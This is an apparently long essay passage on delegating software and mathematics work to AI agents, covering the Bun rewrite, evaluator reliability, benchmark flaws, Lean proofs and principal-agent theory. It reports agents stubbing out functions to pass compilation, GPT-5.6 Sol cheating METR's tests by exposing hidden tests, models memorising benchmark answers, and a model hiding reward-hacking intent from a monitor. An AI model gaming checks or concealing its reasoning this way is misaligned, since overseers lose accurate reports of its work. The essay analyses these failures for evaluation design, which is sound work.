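The tests were essential because nobody could have read a million new lines carefully in 11 days. Sumner could also delegate the job because the old program was an unusually complete specification and the compiler provided another check. Gergely thinks a similar project would need a very thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI.

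That engineer had to notice when the agents met a target in the wrong way. Sumner asked them to make the code compile, but this was too weak a definition of an acceptable result, and they replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

### What Bun's tests missed

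Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running. But by July, he and his colleagues had found and fixed 19 bugs that the translation had introduced. The public release was still a preview then, so the count may have grown since.

One fault occurred because an agent left a temporary number in place, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently none of the tests did. In another, the agents put a necessary instruction inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so a feature that updates web pages during development worked in the developers' version but sometimes broke for users.

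Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, raises a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to find the bugs in a million lines of new code when it had missed so many in the old code. Kelley also calls the new lines unreviewed, but Sumner reports that AI reviewers examined all of them and that he read many himself.

For a translation, the tests mainly had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, and the agents even copied an old counting mistake from the Zig code. Kelley's objection would be decisive if the tests had to show that Bun was free of bugs, which is much harder. The tests are weaker evidence for new features, because there is no earlier program to compare them with. Even for the translation, the 19 faults show that a million checks can miss differences that users notice.

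The tests also didn't measure how easy the new code is to maintain. Sumner says his team finds it very similar to the old code because he asked for a close translation. About 4% of the new code is still in sections where Rust's memory checks don't fully apply, and he plans to reduce this share. Kelley notes that Sumner doesn't say how long the new version takes to compile, which affects how quickly engineers can try a change.

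### When standardizing pays

Bun's developers had built up their tests over several years for other reasons, so Sumner didn't have to count them as a cost of the translation. A company that starts without a specification or tests has to pay for them before it can save anything.

Suppose it costs the payments company 60,000 to standardize how it handles billing disputes, and the standard procedure then saves 25 per dispute. The company recovers its money after 60,000/25 = 2,400 disputes. But if the standard treatment is also worth 10 less per dispute to the company than the old one, perhaps because some customers leave, the company gains only 15 per dispute and needs 4,000 disputes to break even.

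The company's accounts will probably record the 25 but not the 10. After 3,000 disputes, they would show a profit of 15,000 from the project, although the company had lost 15,000.

Some disputes won't fit the procedure at all. Suppose these exceptions go back to an employee, who treats them as she did before. The company saves nothing on them and pays an extra 40 for the failed first attempt:

| Share of disputes that are exceptions | Average gain per dispute | Disputes needed to break even |
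|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 9.5 | about 6,300 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 15,000 |
| 30% | −1.5 | never |

The procedure also has to last long enough to recover its cost. A company with 200 disputes a month needs 20 months to reach 4,000. If the card networks change their rules after a year and the company has to rewrite most of its tests, it may never break even. Standardizing therefore makes most sense for work that is frequent, stable and fairly uniform.

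### What doesn't fit the form

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott criticized governments for simplifying societies to make them "legible", meaning easy to count and administer from a distance. He argued that these simplifications discard practical local knowledge that people depend on. A company can lose the same kind of knowledge when it simplifies a job so that it can check the results.

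The shoemaker's carved last recorded the shape of one person's feet. A factory making standard sizes didn't have that information, so nobody there could use it. Standardization therefore goes further than a bonus, which distorts how workers act on information they still have. A support employee paid for each closed dispute still receives the customer's email and can choose to act on it, but once a form replaces the email, she doesn't know what the customer would have written.

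Suppose a customer deliberately bought the same gift twice and only one arrived. The form asks whether the second charge was a mistake. If she answers no, the program rejects her claim. If she answers yes, it finds two valid orders and also rejects her claim. Both decisions follow the rules, so they pass the company's checks.

Dividing work more finely may also leave fewer people able to recognize such a case. An employee who only issues refunds has little chance to learn why customers dispute a charge. In another analysis of the Hand and Machine Labor study, Atack, Margo and Rhode attribute only 7–15% of the loss of skill in factory jobs to powered machinery, and a larger share to the division of labour.

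A defender of standardization can reply that individual treatment is often worse than people remember. Wright's staff judged the factory version better for products that accounted for 63.2% of the matched operations, and preferred the handmade version for products that accounted for only 5.6%. But they had deliberately looked for factory goods that weren't inferior, so these figures don't measure how often standardization reduced quality.

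More practically, the company can standardize common cases and leave the rest to people. The form could include the question "Is anything else wrong?" and send the dispute straight to an employee if the customer answers yes. If this reduces the extra cost of an exception from 40 to 5, and 20% of disputes are exceptions, the break-even point falls from 15,000 disputes to about 5,500. The company also keeps an employee who reads what customers write in their own words.

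Whether this is enough depends on how many cases the form handles badly, and some signs of that appear in everyday work. Employees may handle a growing share of disputes as exceptions each month. They may invent an order number because the form won't accept an empty box, or keep a private spreadsheet of details the form has no space for. Customers may complain about problems that fit none of the categories.

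These signs can be ambiguous. Exceptions may increase because a new shop has joined the service and its customers have different problems, in which case the company may only need another category. A low number of exceptions is not necessarily reassuring. If the form has no "other" option, customers with unusual problems have to choose the nearest category or give up, and the company will record few exceptions.

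## Building automated evaluators and testing whether they can be trusted

Standardizing a job defines an acceptable result, but the company still needs an evaluator to judge each result. An automated evaluator can reject a good repair, so that an engineer redoes finished work, or accept a bad one, leaving customers to discover the fault.

Evaluators also differ in what their acceptance establishes. For the repair to double billing, the main possibilities are:

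| Evaluator | What acceptance establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | The code gave the expected result in every case tried | Untested cases, and whether the code is readable |
| Formal proof | The code has a precisely stated property in every possible case | Whether the statement expresses what the company wants |
| Written rubric scored by a model | A model found the features on a list, such as an explanation of each change | Anything not on the list, and features present only in appearance |
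| Model as a general judge | A model considers the repair good, or better than another one | Faults the model can't recognize |
| Model assisting a person | A person approved the repair after reading evidence the model collected | Faults outside the places the model pointed to |

### Why accuracy on a sample is not enough

Suppose the company tests an evaluator on 200 old repairs, half of them good and half bad. It accepts 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so its verdict is right 87.5% of the time. But the head of the payments team needs to know what share of the accepted repairs are bad, and that also depends on how often the AI agent's repairs are bad.

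| Good repairs among 1,000 | Good repairs accepted | Bad repairs accepted | Bad share of accepted repairs | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 20 | 2% | 94% |
| 600 | 570 | 80 | 12% | 89% |
| 200 | 190 | 160 | 46% | 83% |

The evaluator is the same in every row. Between the last two rows its accuracy falls by only six percentage points, while the bad share of accepted work nearly quadruples. If g is the share of work that is good, s the share of good work the evaluator accepts and f the share of bad work it accepts, the bad share of accepted work is

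(1 − g)f / ((1 − g)f + gs)

To keep this share at 5% when only 20% of the work is good, f has to fall from 20% to about 1.25%. An evaluator that is good enough for routine repairs may therefore be far from good enough for difficult ones, even if it judges both equally accurately.

### Tests that experts had already approved

Program tests are the most common automated evaluators for code, and the companies that build AI models have spent a lot of expert time on them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 faults from real software projects, each with tests that check whether a model has fixed it. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews in all. Running the tests afterwards takes no expert time.

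The reviews still missed a great deal. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed to solve. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details the description never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the fault but gave the function another name failed.

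About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might have scored only about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%. The audit provides much less evidence about tests that accept bad work, because such tests make a problem look easy and OpenAI chose problems that looked hard.

Some models had inside knowledge of SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a detail that the description didn't spell out, and the model's written reasoning included that detail from the project's later release notes. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

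OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If only 70% are sound, at least ten percentage points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

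### Models that help a person check

The second audit also compared checking by AI agents with checking by people. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and classed 249 as broken.

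The agent-assisted review raised few false alarms, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. But it found at most 80% of the tasks the engineers considered broken. The two reviews agreed less about why tasks were broken, with a 74% overlap on the categories the agents had flagged.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If this result is typical, AI assistants are weakest at noticing what a test leaves out, and those gaps let bad work get accepted.

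Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher. A payments engineer who reads only the repairs an AI assistant marks as doubtful has the same problem. She saves time by skipping the rest, but she can't find out how many faults they contain.

### Rubrics and general judges

Tests can't score an apology to a customer or the clarity of a piece of code. A company can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a language model award the points. An engineer who disagrees with the total score can see which criterion led to it.

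The scoring rule needs as much care as the criteria. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for reproducing the fault, fixing it, explaining the change, choosing clear names and avoiding duplicated code. A repair that still charges customers twice can score four out of five. The company should make the fix a condition of acceptance and award points only for the other four criteria.

A model's accuracy on one rubric is weak evidence of its accuracy on another, because the same model may apply a precise criterion well and a vague one badly. For example, "gives the refund date" is easier to apply consistently than "shows appropriate concern". For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI uses trained human reviewers to grade each result as a whole. It calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

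A general judge gets no list and decides which of two answers is better, or whether a single answer is good enough. It can agree often with other models, but that doesn't show how often it would agree with an experienced engineer. In the experiment on imperfect reward models, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with the researchers' measure of quality, which was based on two reward models, on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, and those two models agreed with each other on 91.4%.

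In Kirgis and colleagues' research experiment, human experts were no more willing than the AI reviewers to accept the agents' papers. That is encouraging, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have matched the experts equally well. A fair test also needs good papers, to see whether the reviewer accepts them.

An automated judge costs little to run, so a company can use it on every repair. The main expense is the expert time spent checking whether its verdicts are right.

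### When the work adapts to the evaluator

An evaluator's error rate on old work can be a poor guide to its error rate once developers use its verdicts in training. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 repairs are good, and the evaluator catches 640 of the bad ones but accepts the other 160. All 160 charge the wrong amount when two customers pay at the same moment, which the evaluator doesn't test.

The developer now rewards the model whenever the evaluator accepts its work. The 190 good repairs and 160 flawed ones it accepted each earn the same reward, and the rest earn nothing. Under strong training with the penalty described earlier, the rejected kinds of repair disappear and the accepted kinds stay in the same proportions to each other. The evaluator then accepts every repair, but 46% of them have the flaw.

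The training raised the share of good repairs from 20% to 54%. But the evaluator, which used to accept a fifth of the bad repairs, now accepts all of them, so it no longer separates good work from bad. Anyone who saw its acceptance rate rise from 35% to 100% would naturally conclude that nearly all the repairs were good. Retesting the evaluator on the old sample wouldn't reveal the problem, because the evaluator hasn't changed.

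Training can also make a flaw more common if the evaluator scores it higher than good work. For example, one reward model that Wang and colleagues tested scored invented details higher than admissions of uncertainty.

Selection has a similar effect without any training. Suppose an evaluator's score is a repair's true quality plus a random error, with both following bell curves of equal width. If the company keeps the highest-scoring of 64 repairs, on average half of that repair's score advantage over a typical one is error. Generating more repairs increases both the true quality and the error of the one selected, on average.

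### A judge related to the worker

A second evaluator helps most if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each accept 95% of good repairs and 20% of bad ones, and the company accepts a repair only if both do. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 32 of the 800 bad repairs are accepted, and the bad share of accepted repairs falls from 46% to 15%. If both make the same mistakes, the share stays at 46%.

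The same reasoning applies to an evaluator and the AI agent it judges. If both come from the same family of models, they have probably learned from much of the same text. If the agent has wrongly learned that a bank never sends the same confirmation twice, it will write code that relies on this, and the evaluator may miss the error.

Evidence that developers should worry about this is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that reward models overrated answers from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with reward models from other families. But models trained against a related reward model didn't gain more unearned reward than models trained against an unrelated one. Both results come from small models and may not hold for larger ones. Earlier work they cite found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors. It seems sensible to choose a judge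 from another family when a suitable one is available, and to test the judge whichever family it comes from.

### When an AI agent attacks the test

A capable AI agent may also deliberately get around an evaluator. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

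METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task prohibited. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate then depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

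| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding these attempts removes all data for several of the longest informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

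A company that wants the work done has good reason to count cheating as failure, because it can't use a repair that passes the test without fixing the problem. But this scoring doesn't show what the model could have done without cheating, since a model that copies the answer to a ten-hour task might have been able to solve it.

All three figures also depend on METR having noticed the cheating. If such tests detect less cheating in a later model, the model may have become more honest or better at hiding it. METR makes a similar point about undesirable behaviour in general, and says that telling which explanation is right would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

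### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an evaluator can reject almost every wrong answer. A computer can check every step of a proof that a person or an AI system writes in the programming language Lean. The word "sorry" marks a step that the author has not proved, so a complete proof does not contain it. According to Quartz (2026), the solutions to ten long-standing problems that OpenAI published in August 2026 contained no such markers.

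Without such a check, judging research mathematics is slow. In February, OpenAI attempted the ten problems in the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

The largest demonstration came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours because a sign error had invalidated an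 argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 others.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Suppose it solved 372 and produced a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. An evaluator that accepted 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones would accept 353 correct proofs and 726 wrong ones. If it accepted only one wrong proof in a thousand, it would accept about four. Work that usually fails is worth delegating on this scale only with a check as strict as Lean.

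Writing a proof in Lean takes additional work, but it can take less time than finding the proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The model spent about 88 hours developing the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But more than half of the October results still lacked a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is mainly concerned about these, though he expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable.

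### What a proof checker doesn't certify

Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from the definitions. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means.

Suppose the payments company wants a proof that its software never charges an order twice. An AI agent might formalize this as "no two charges have the same charge number" and prove it. The proof is correct, but the software gives every charge a new number, so the statement is true even if the software charges the same order ten times.

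Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that match is often much easier than checking a proof. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library and takes only nine lines, so an expert can read it very carefully.

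A business has no such library for its own terms. It would have to define an order, a charge and a refund, and a mistake in any definition could make the proof worthless. So formal proofs will probably help the payments company most with small, precisely defined parts of its software.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting valid proof even though the written one was still wrong.

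Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

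The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters much more to a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results, because Lean may never have checked that result as the paper states it.

Multitask theory would also lead us to expect problems with readability, since Lean accepts valid proofs whether they are clear or clumsy. Infobae reports that the writing in the October manuscripts varies widely in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI rubbish, while another mathematician thought those he had read cited other people's work better. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers.

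### How much more a company can delegate

Evaluators have most expanded the range of work that can be delegated in areas where they almost never accept a wrong result. A proof checker lets mathematicians rely on a theorem after reading only its statement and definitions. A thorough test suite allowed the translation of Bun to be delegated, although the suite missed at least 19 faults.

For many other tasks, an automated evaluator is more useful for reducing what an expert has to read. When only 200 of 1,000 repairs are good, the evaluator in the first example accepts 350, including 190 of the good ones. An engineer who reads only those 350 does about a third of the reading and misses ten good repairs. The company then delegates the writing and much of the checking, but the engineer still makes the final decision.

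Automated evaluators have helped less with work such as readable code or open-ended research, where experts have trouble agreeing on what is good. A model can score this work cheaply, but the company needs evidence that its scores agree with expert judgment before relying on them.

### Testing an evaluator before relying on it

The head of the payments team could test an evaluator in six steps:

1. She collects repairs by the AI agent she plans to use, on the kinds of fault she plans to delegate. She adds some older repairs that passed every check and later caused trouble.
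2. At least two engineers judge each repair before they see the evaluator's verdict, as OpenAI's reviewers did with SWE-bench Pro. If the engineers often disagree, she needs a clearer definition of a good repair before she can test anything.
3. She calculates separate acceptance rates for good and bad repairs, using plenty of bad ones. If the evaluator accepts none of 30 bad repairs, its true acceptance rate for bad work could still be almost 10%. With none of 300, it is probably below 1%.
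4. She has an engineer or another AI agent write bad repairs that are meant to pass, such as code that recognizes the test cases. If some get through, she looks for what they have in common.
5. She estimates how much of the agent's work is good and uses the formula to predict the bad share of accepted repairs. She can then compare the likely damage with the cost of a better check.
6. Once the evaluator is in use, an engineer regularly reads a random sample of accepted repairs. Her verdicts stay out of the agent's training. The team repeats the whole test whenever the agent, the evaluator or the type of work changes.

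Suppose the team expects 60% of the agent's repairs to be good, and the engineer reads 50 accepted ones each month. She should find about six bad repairs. If she finds 23, either the agent now does much worse work or it has learned to produce a fault the evaluator can't detect. She will have to examine the faults in those 23 repairs to find out which.

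## Choosing between judging results and prescribing methods

Even a well-tested evaluator costs money to run. The head of the payments team could judge an AI agent by its repairs and leave the method to the agent, which is called output-based evaluation. She could instead prescribe how to make the repairs and check that the agent followed her instructions, which is called input monitoring.

Suppose a successful repair is worth 100 and a failed one is worth nothing. Monitoring a prescribed method costs 5. Judging the result costs 20, but an agent who knows the right method will then use it. If the head of the team picks the right method 90% of the time, prescribing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, compared with 100 − 20 = 80 for delegating. If she picks the right method only half the time, prescribing is worth 45 and delegating is still worth 80. Delegating is better whenever her chance of being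 right is below 85%.

### Why risky work often carries strong rewards

The basic reward formula predicts weaker incentives where results are riskier. Canice Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reviews the evidence by occupation and finds little support for this. Of eleven studies of executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones, and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecropping found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were riskier. Three of five studies of franchising and sales forces found that companies in riskier businesses relied more on franchisees, who keep most of what they earn. The other two found no relationship.

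To explain the pattern, Prendergast imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. It knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there and pays the project manager a salary with a small bonus. It knows very little about Armenia, so it leaves the decisions to the local manager and ties his pay to the project's profit. Profit is a noisier measure in Armenia, but the company has no better way to tell whether he is doing the right things.

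In the model behind this example, an agent can work on one of several activities. He knows what each would be worth today, while the principal knows only their average values and how widely they vary. If she paid him for effort and let him choose, he would always pick the activity he slightly prefers. So she can either assign him an activity and monitor his effort, or let him choose and pay him by results.

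If the values of two activities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the better one is worth, on average, σ/√π (about 0.56σ) more than the mean. If we ignore the agent's small private preference, delegating is worthwhile when this gain exceeds the extra cost of judging results. With an extra cost of 15, as in the repair example, σ must be above about 27. With three activities, the gain rises to about 0.85σ and the threshold falls to about 18. The agent's knowledge is worth more when a job offers more options, so complex jobs can be good candidates for payment by results if there is a good measure of the overall result.

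When uncertainty is moderate, the principal may do best to rule out the least promising activity and let the agent choose among the rest, while still monitoring only his effort.

Studies of franchising support this explanation. In all eight studies that Prendergast reviews on the subject, companies were more likely to franchise outlets that were hard to supervise directly, such as those in rural areas or far from headquarters. Lafontaine found that riskier businesses franchised more, but that among businesses that franchised, risk had no statistically significant relationship with the royalty rate. Risk seems to have affected who made the decisions more than how strongly the company rewarded the people making them.

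Rao's study of farming in Andhra Pradesh found that tobacco farmers were more likely than rice farmers to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole crop, an arrangement that exposed them to all of the risk, even though tobacco yields were much less certain. Rao attributes this to tobacco farmers having more decisions to make. Rice farmers could do little when the price of rice changed, because land that suits rice is usually unsuitable for other crops.

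DeVaro and Kurtulus (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, tested the theory using a 1998 survey of British workplaces. Riskier workplaces gave workers more authority, and workers with more authority were more likely to have incentive pay. After controlling for authority, the researchers found stronger evidence that risk goes with weaker incentives, as one would expect if earlier studies had mixed up two opposite effects. But these are correlations, and a company might have delegated authority and offered incentive pay for some other reason.

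*Specific knowledge and performance measurement* (Raith, 2008) presents a model in which it is generally best to base an agent's pay on both inputs and output. Pay based on inputs exposes the agent to the least risk, but only pay based on output encourages him to use what he knows. The head of the payments team might require a new test with every repair, which is easy to check, and otherwise judge the agent by whether the fault comes back.

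### Restricting what else the agent may do

Propositions 3 and 4 of the 1991 paper seem to lead to the opposite advice about uncertain work. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who decides which private activities an employee may pursue during working hours. The employer can forbid an activity but can't limit the time spent on it, since a ban on personal phone calls, for example, is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day.

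The employee spends time on a private activity until another hour is worth only α to her, which is what she would earn from an hour of her main job. In the model, all of this time comes out of the main job, so the employer should allow the activity only if its total value to the employee exceeds the company's loss. The employer cares about this value because the employee will accept a lower salary in return for it.

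For example, suppose an hour of repairs is worth 1 to the payments company. An engineer has a project of her own on which t hours are worth 1.5t − ½t² to her:

| Reward α | Hours on her own project | Value to her | Repairs lost | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.805 | 0.7 | Allow it |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.105 | 1.3 | Forbid it |

The project is equally worthwhile in both rows, but under the weak reward she spends too long on it. With these numbers, the company should allow it only if α is above ½.

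According to Proposition 3, an employer who rewards the main job more strongly should also give the worker more freedom. Whether she should forbid an activity depends less on its value than on how easily the worker would spend too much time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that she may be right to forbid one private activity and allow another, even if the forbidden one would be worth more for any given amount of time.

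By Proposition 4, the best α is lower when performance is harder to measure, so the employer should forbid more. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary, and people who work from home should have more of their pay tied to performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, though such rules can also remain after the work becomes easier to measure.

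These propositions are about an agent's private business, not how she does her job. Applying them to working methods extends them, but the reasoning is similar if some methods appeal to the agent for reasons the principal doesn't share.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Both papers connect freedom with strong rewards, but they differ about when to use them because their definitions of uncertainty differ. For Holmstrom and Milgrom, uncertainty is σ², the noise in the performance measure, which makes results less useful as a basis for reward. For Prendergast, uncertainty is how widely the value of the possible actions varies, and therefore how much the principal loses by not knowing which is best. This kind of uncertainty makes the agent's knowledge more useful.

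Ben-Ner, Kong and Lluis (2011), in *Uncertainty, Task Environment, and Organization Design*, separated uncertainty inside the job from uncertainty in the market in a mid-1990s survey of 530 Minnesota firms. They measured the first by asking how complex, varied and non-routine ordinary employees' work was, and the second by how much the industry's income varied over five years. Uncertainty inside the job was associated with more delegation and, through delegation, with more incentive pay. Market uncertainty had little effect, especially on how firms treated individual employees and teams. DeVaro and Kurtulus had relied on whether managers called their market turbulent, which is a less direct measure of how hard it is to know what an employee should do.

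A laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of noise. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González found that principals offered higher fixed pay and weaker performance pay when the link between effort and output was noisier, as the standard theory predicts. Unexpectedly, agents produced substantially more in the noisier setting, despite the weaker incentives.

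With the two kinds of uncertainty kept apart, the payments team's work falls into four groups:

| | Result easy to judge | Result hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal knows the right method** | Use whichever approach costs less: correcting text on the receipt page | Prescribe the method: retiring a secret key |
| **Agent knows better** | Judge the result: finding an obscure fault that a test can reproduce | Neither approach works well: reorganizing the code that records payments |

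The head of a team can give a complete checklist for retiring a secret key, but she has no practical way to check the result. When the task is to fix an obscure fault, she can't say in advance where to look, but she can see whether the failing test now passes.

The last group is much harder. Suppose she picks the right way to reorganize the code only half the time, so prescribing is still worth 45. The agent knows the right way but follows it only 40% of the time, because her measure of the result is poor and the agent otherwise does whatever scores better on it. Delegating is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. She should prescribe, even though she will be wrong half the time, unless she can improve the measure enough that the agent chooses correctly more than 65% of the time.

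She may do better by first reducing one of the two uncertainties. If paying an expert 15 to study the code raises her chance of picking the right method to 80%, prescribing is worth 80 − 5 − 15 = 60. If spending 30 instead of 20 on judging the result makes the agent choose correctly 85% of the time, delegating is worth 85 − 30 = 55. She could also ask the agent to propose several designs and choose among them herself. In one of Prendergast's extensions, such advice makes input monitoring more attractive, but with enough uncertainty the principal still prefers to judge results.

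Work in this group may be fairly common, because the two uncertainties often rise together. A manager in Armenia can disguise a failing project more easily if headquarters doesn't know the local accounting. Prendergast also gives the example of a hospital that judges a surgeon by how many patients die, which gives her a reason to avoid risky cases. Her colleagues would probably notice if she did this with appendectomies, which follow standard guidelines, but not with experimental surgery. If the measure becomes unreliable fast enough as work becomes less familiar, it can be best to judge familiar work by results and monitor the method of unfamiliar work, which reverses the theory's main prediction.

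### Rewarding answers or reasoning steps

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model to reason. They can reward a correct final answer (outcome supervision) or each sound step along the way (process supervision). Process supervision resembles input monitoring, although whoever scores the steps usually judges whether they are valid without dictating which steps to take.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps in school mathematics. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and feedback on final answers took much less labelling. But to get sound reasoning as well, the researchers had to score the steps or use a reward model that imitated such scores. Among correct answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from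 the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

A year later, process supervision looked better on accuracy too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used reward models to choose among many attempts at competition problems. The model trained on scored steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

The approach that spread in 2025 nevertheless relied mainly on outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. The company reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model's success rate on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried scoring steps, and found it useful for ranking finished answers but not worth the trouble in training. Steps were hard to define, unfinished arguments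 were hard to judge, and using a model to score steps made reward hacking more likely.

This result fits Prendergast's argument rather well. Mathematics answers are easy to check, and people can't say in advance which line of reasoning will succeed, so the developers gain by letting the model search. This finding is weaker evidence about work whose results are hard to judge.

Rewarding a process can also make it less useful as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to read another's written reasoning. It often caught reward hacking because the reasoning described it. But when the researchers strongly penalized such reasoning in training, the model stopped stating its intention to hack the reward and kept doing it. They recommended reading the reasoning without training directly against it. A company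 can likewise use an AI agent's log to investigate problems without making a tidy log part of how it judges success.

Later findings suggest that judging results and prescribing methods both still depend on how well the work can be checked. Some models in Wang and colleagues' experiment learned to look diligent instead of answering, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, which judged results. Lean avoids most of this problem because it checks the steps of a proof without prescribing how to find them, but few of the payments team's tasks can be checked this way.

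### Permissions as a substitute for measurement

A company that can't measure everything an AI agent does can restrict the agent's actions, much as the employer in Proposition 3 forbids private activities. Suppose access to the live payments service saves 5 per repair, but in one repair out of a hundred the agent uses it in a way that does 1,000 of damage. The expected damage is 10 per repair, which exceeds the saving, so the company should withhold access. If it can buy monitoring that costs 1 per repair and stops nine out of ten such actions in time, the expected damage falls to 1. The company should then grant access, because it gains 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 per repair.

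Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat this as a choice between different sets of decisions to delegate. Their principal considers how accurate an AI agent's beliefs are, how closely its goals match hers, and its "reach", the range of actions available to it. She is willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's goals match hers almost perfectly. She can delegate a particular kind of decision despite a fair amount of disagreement between their goals if the agent knows enough more than she does.

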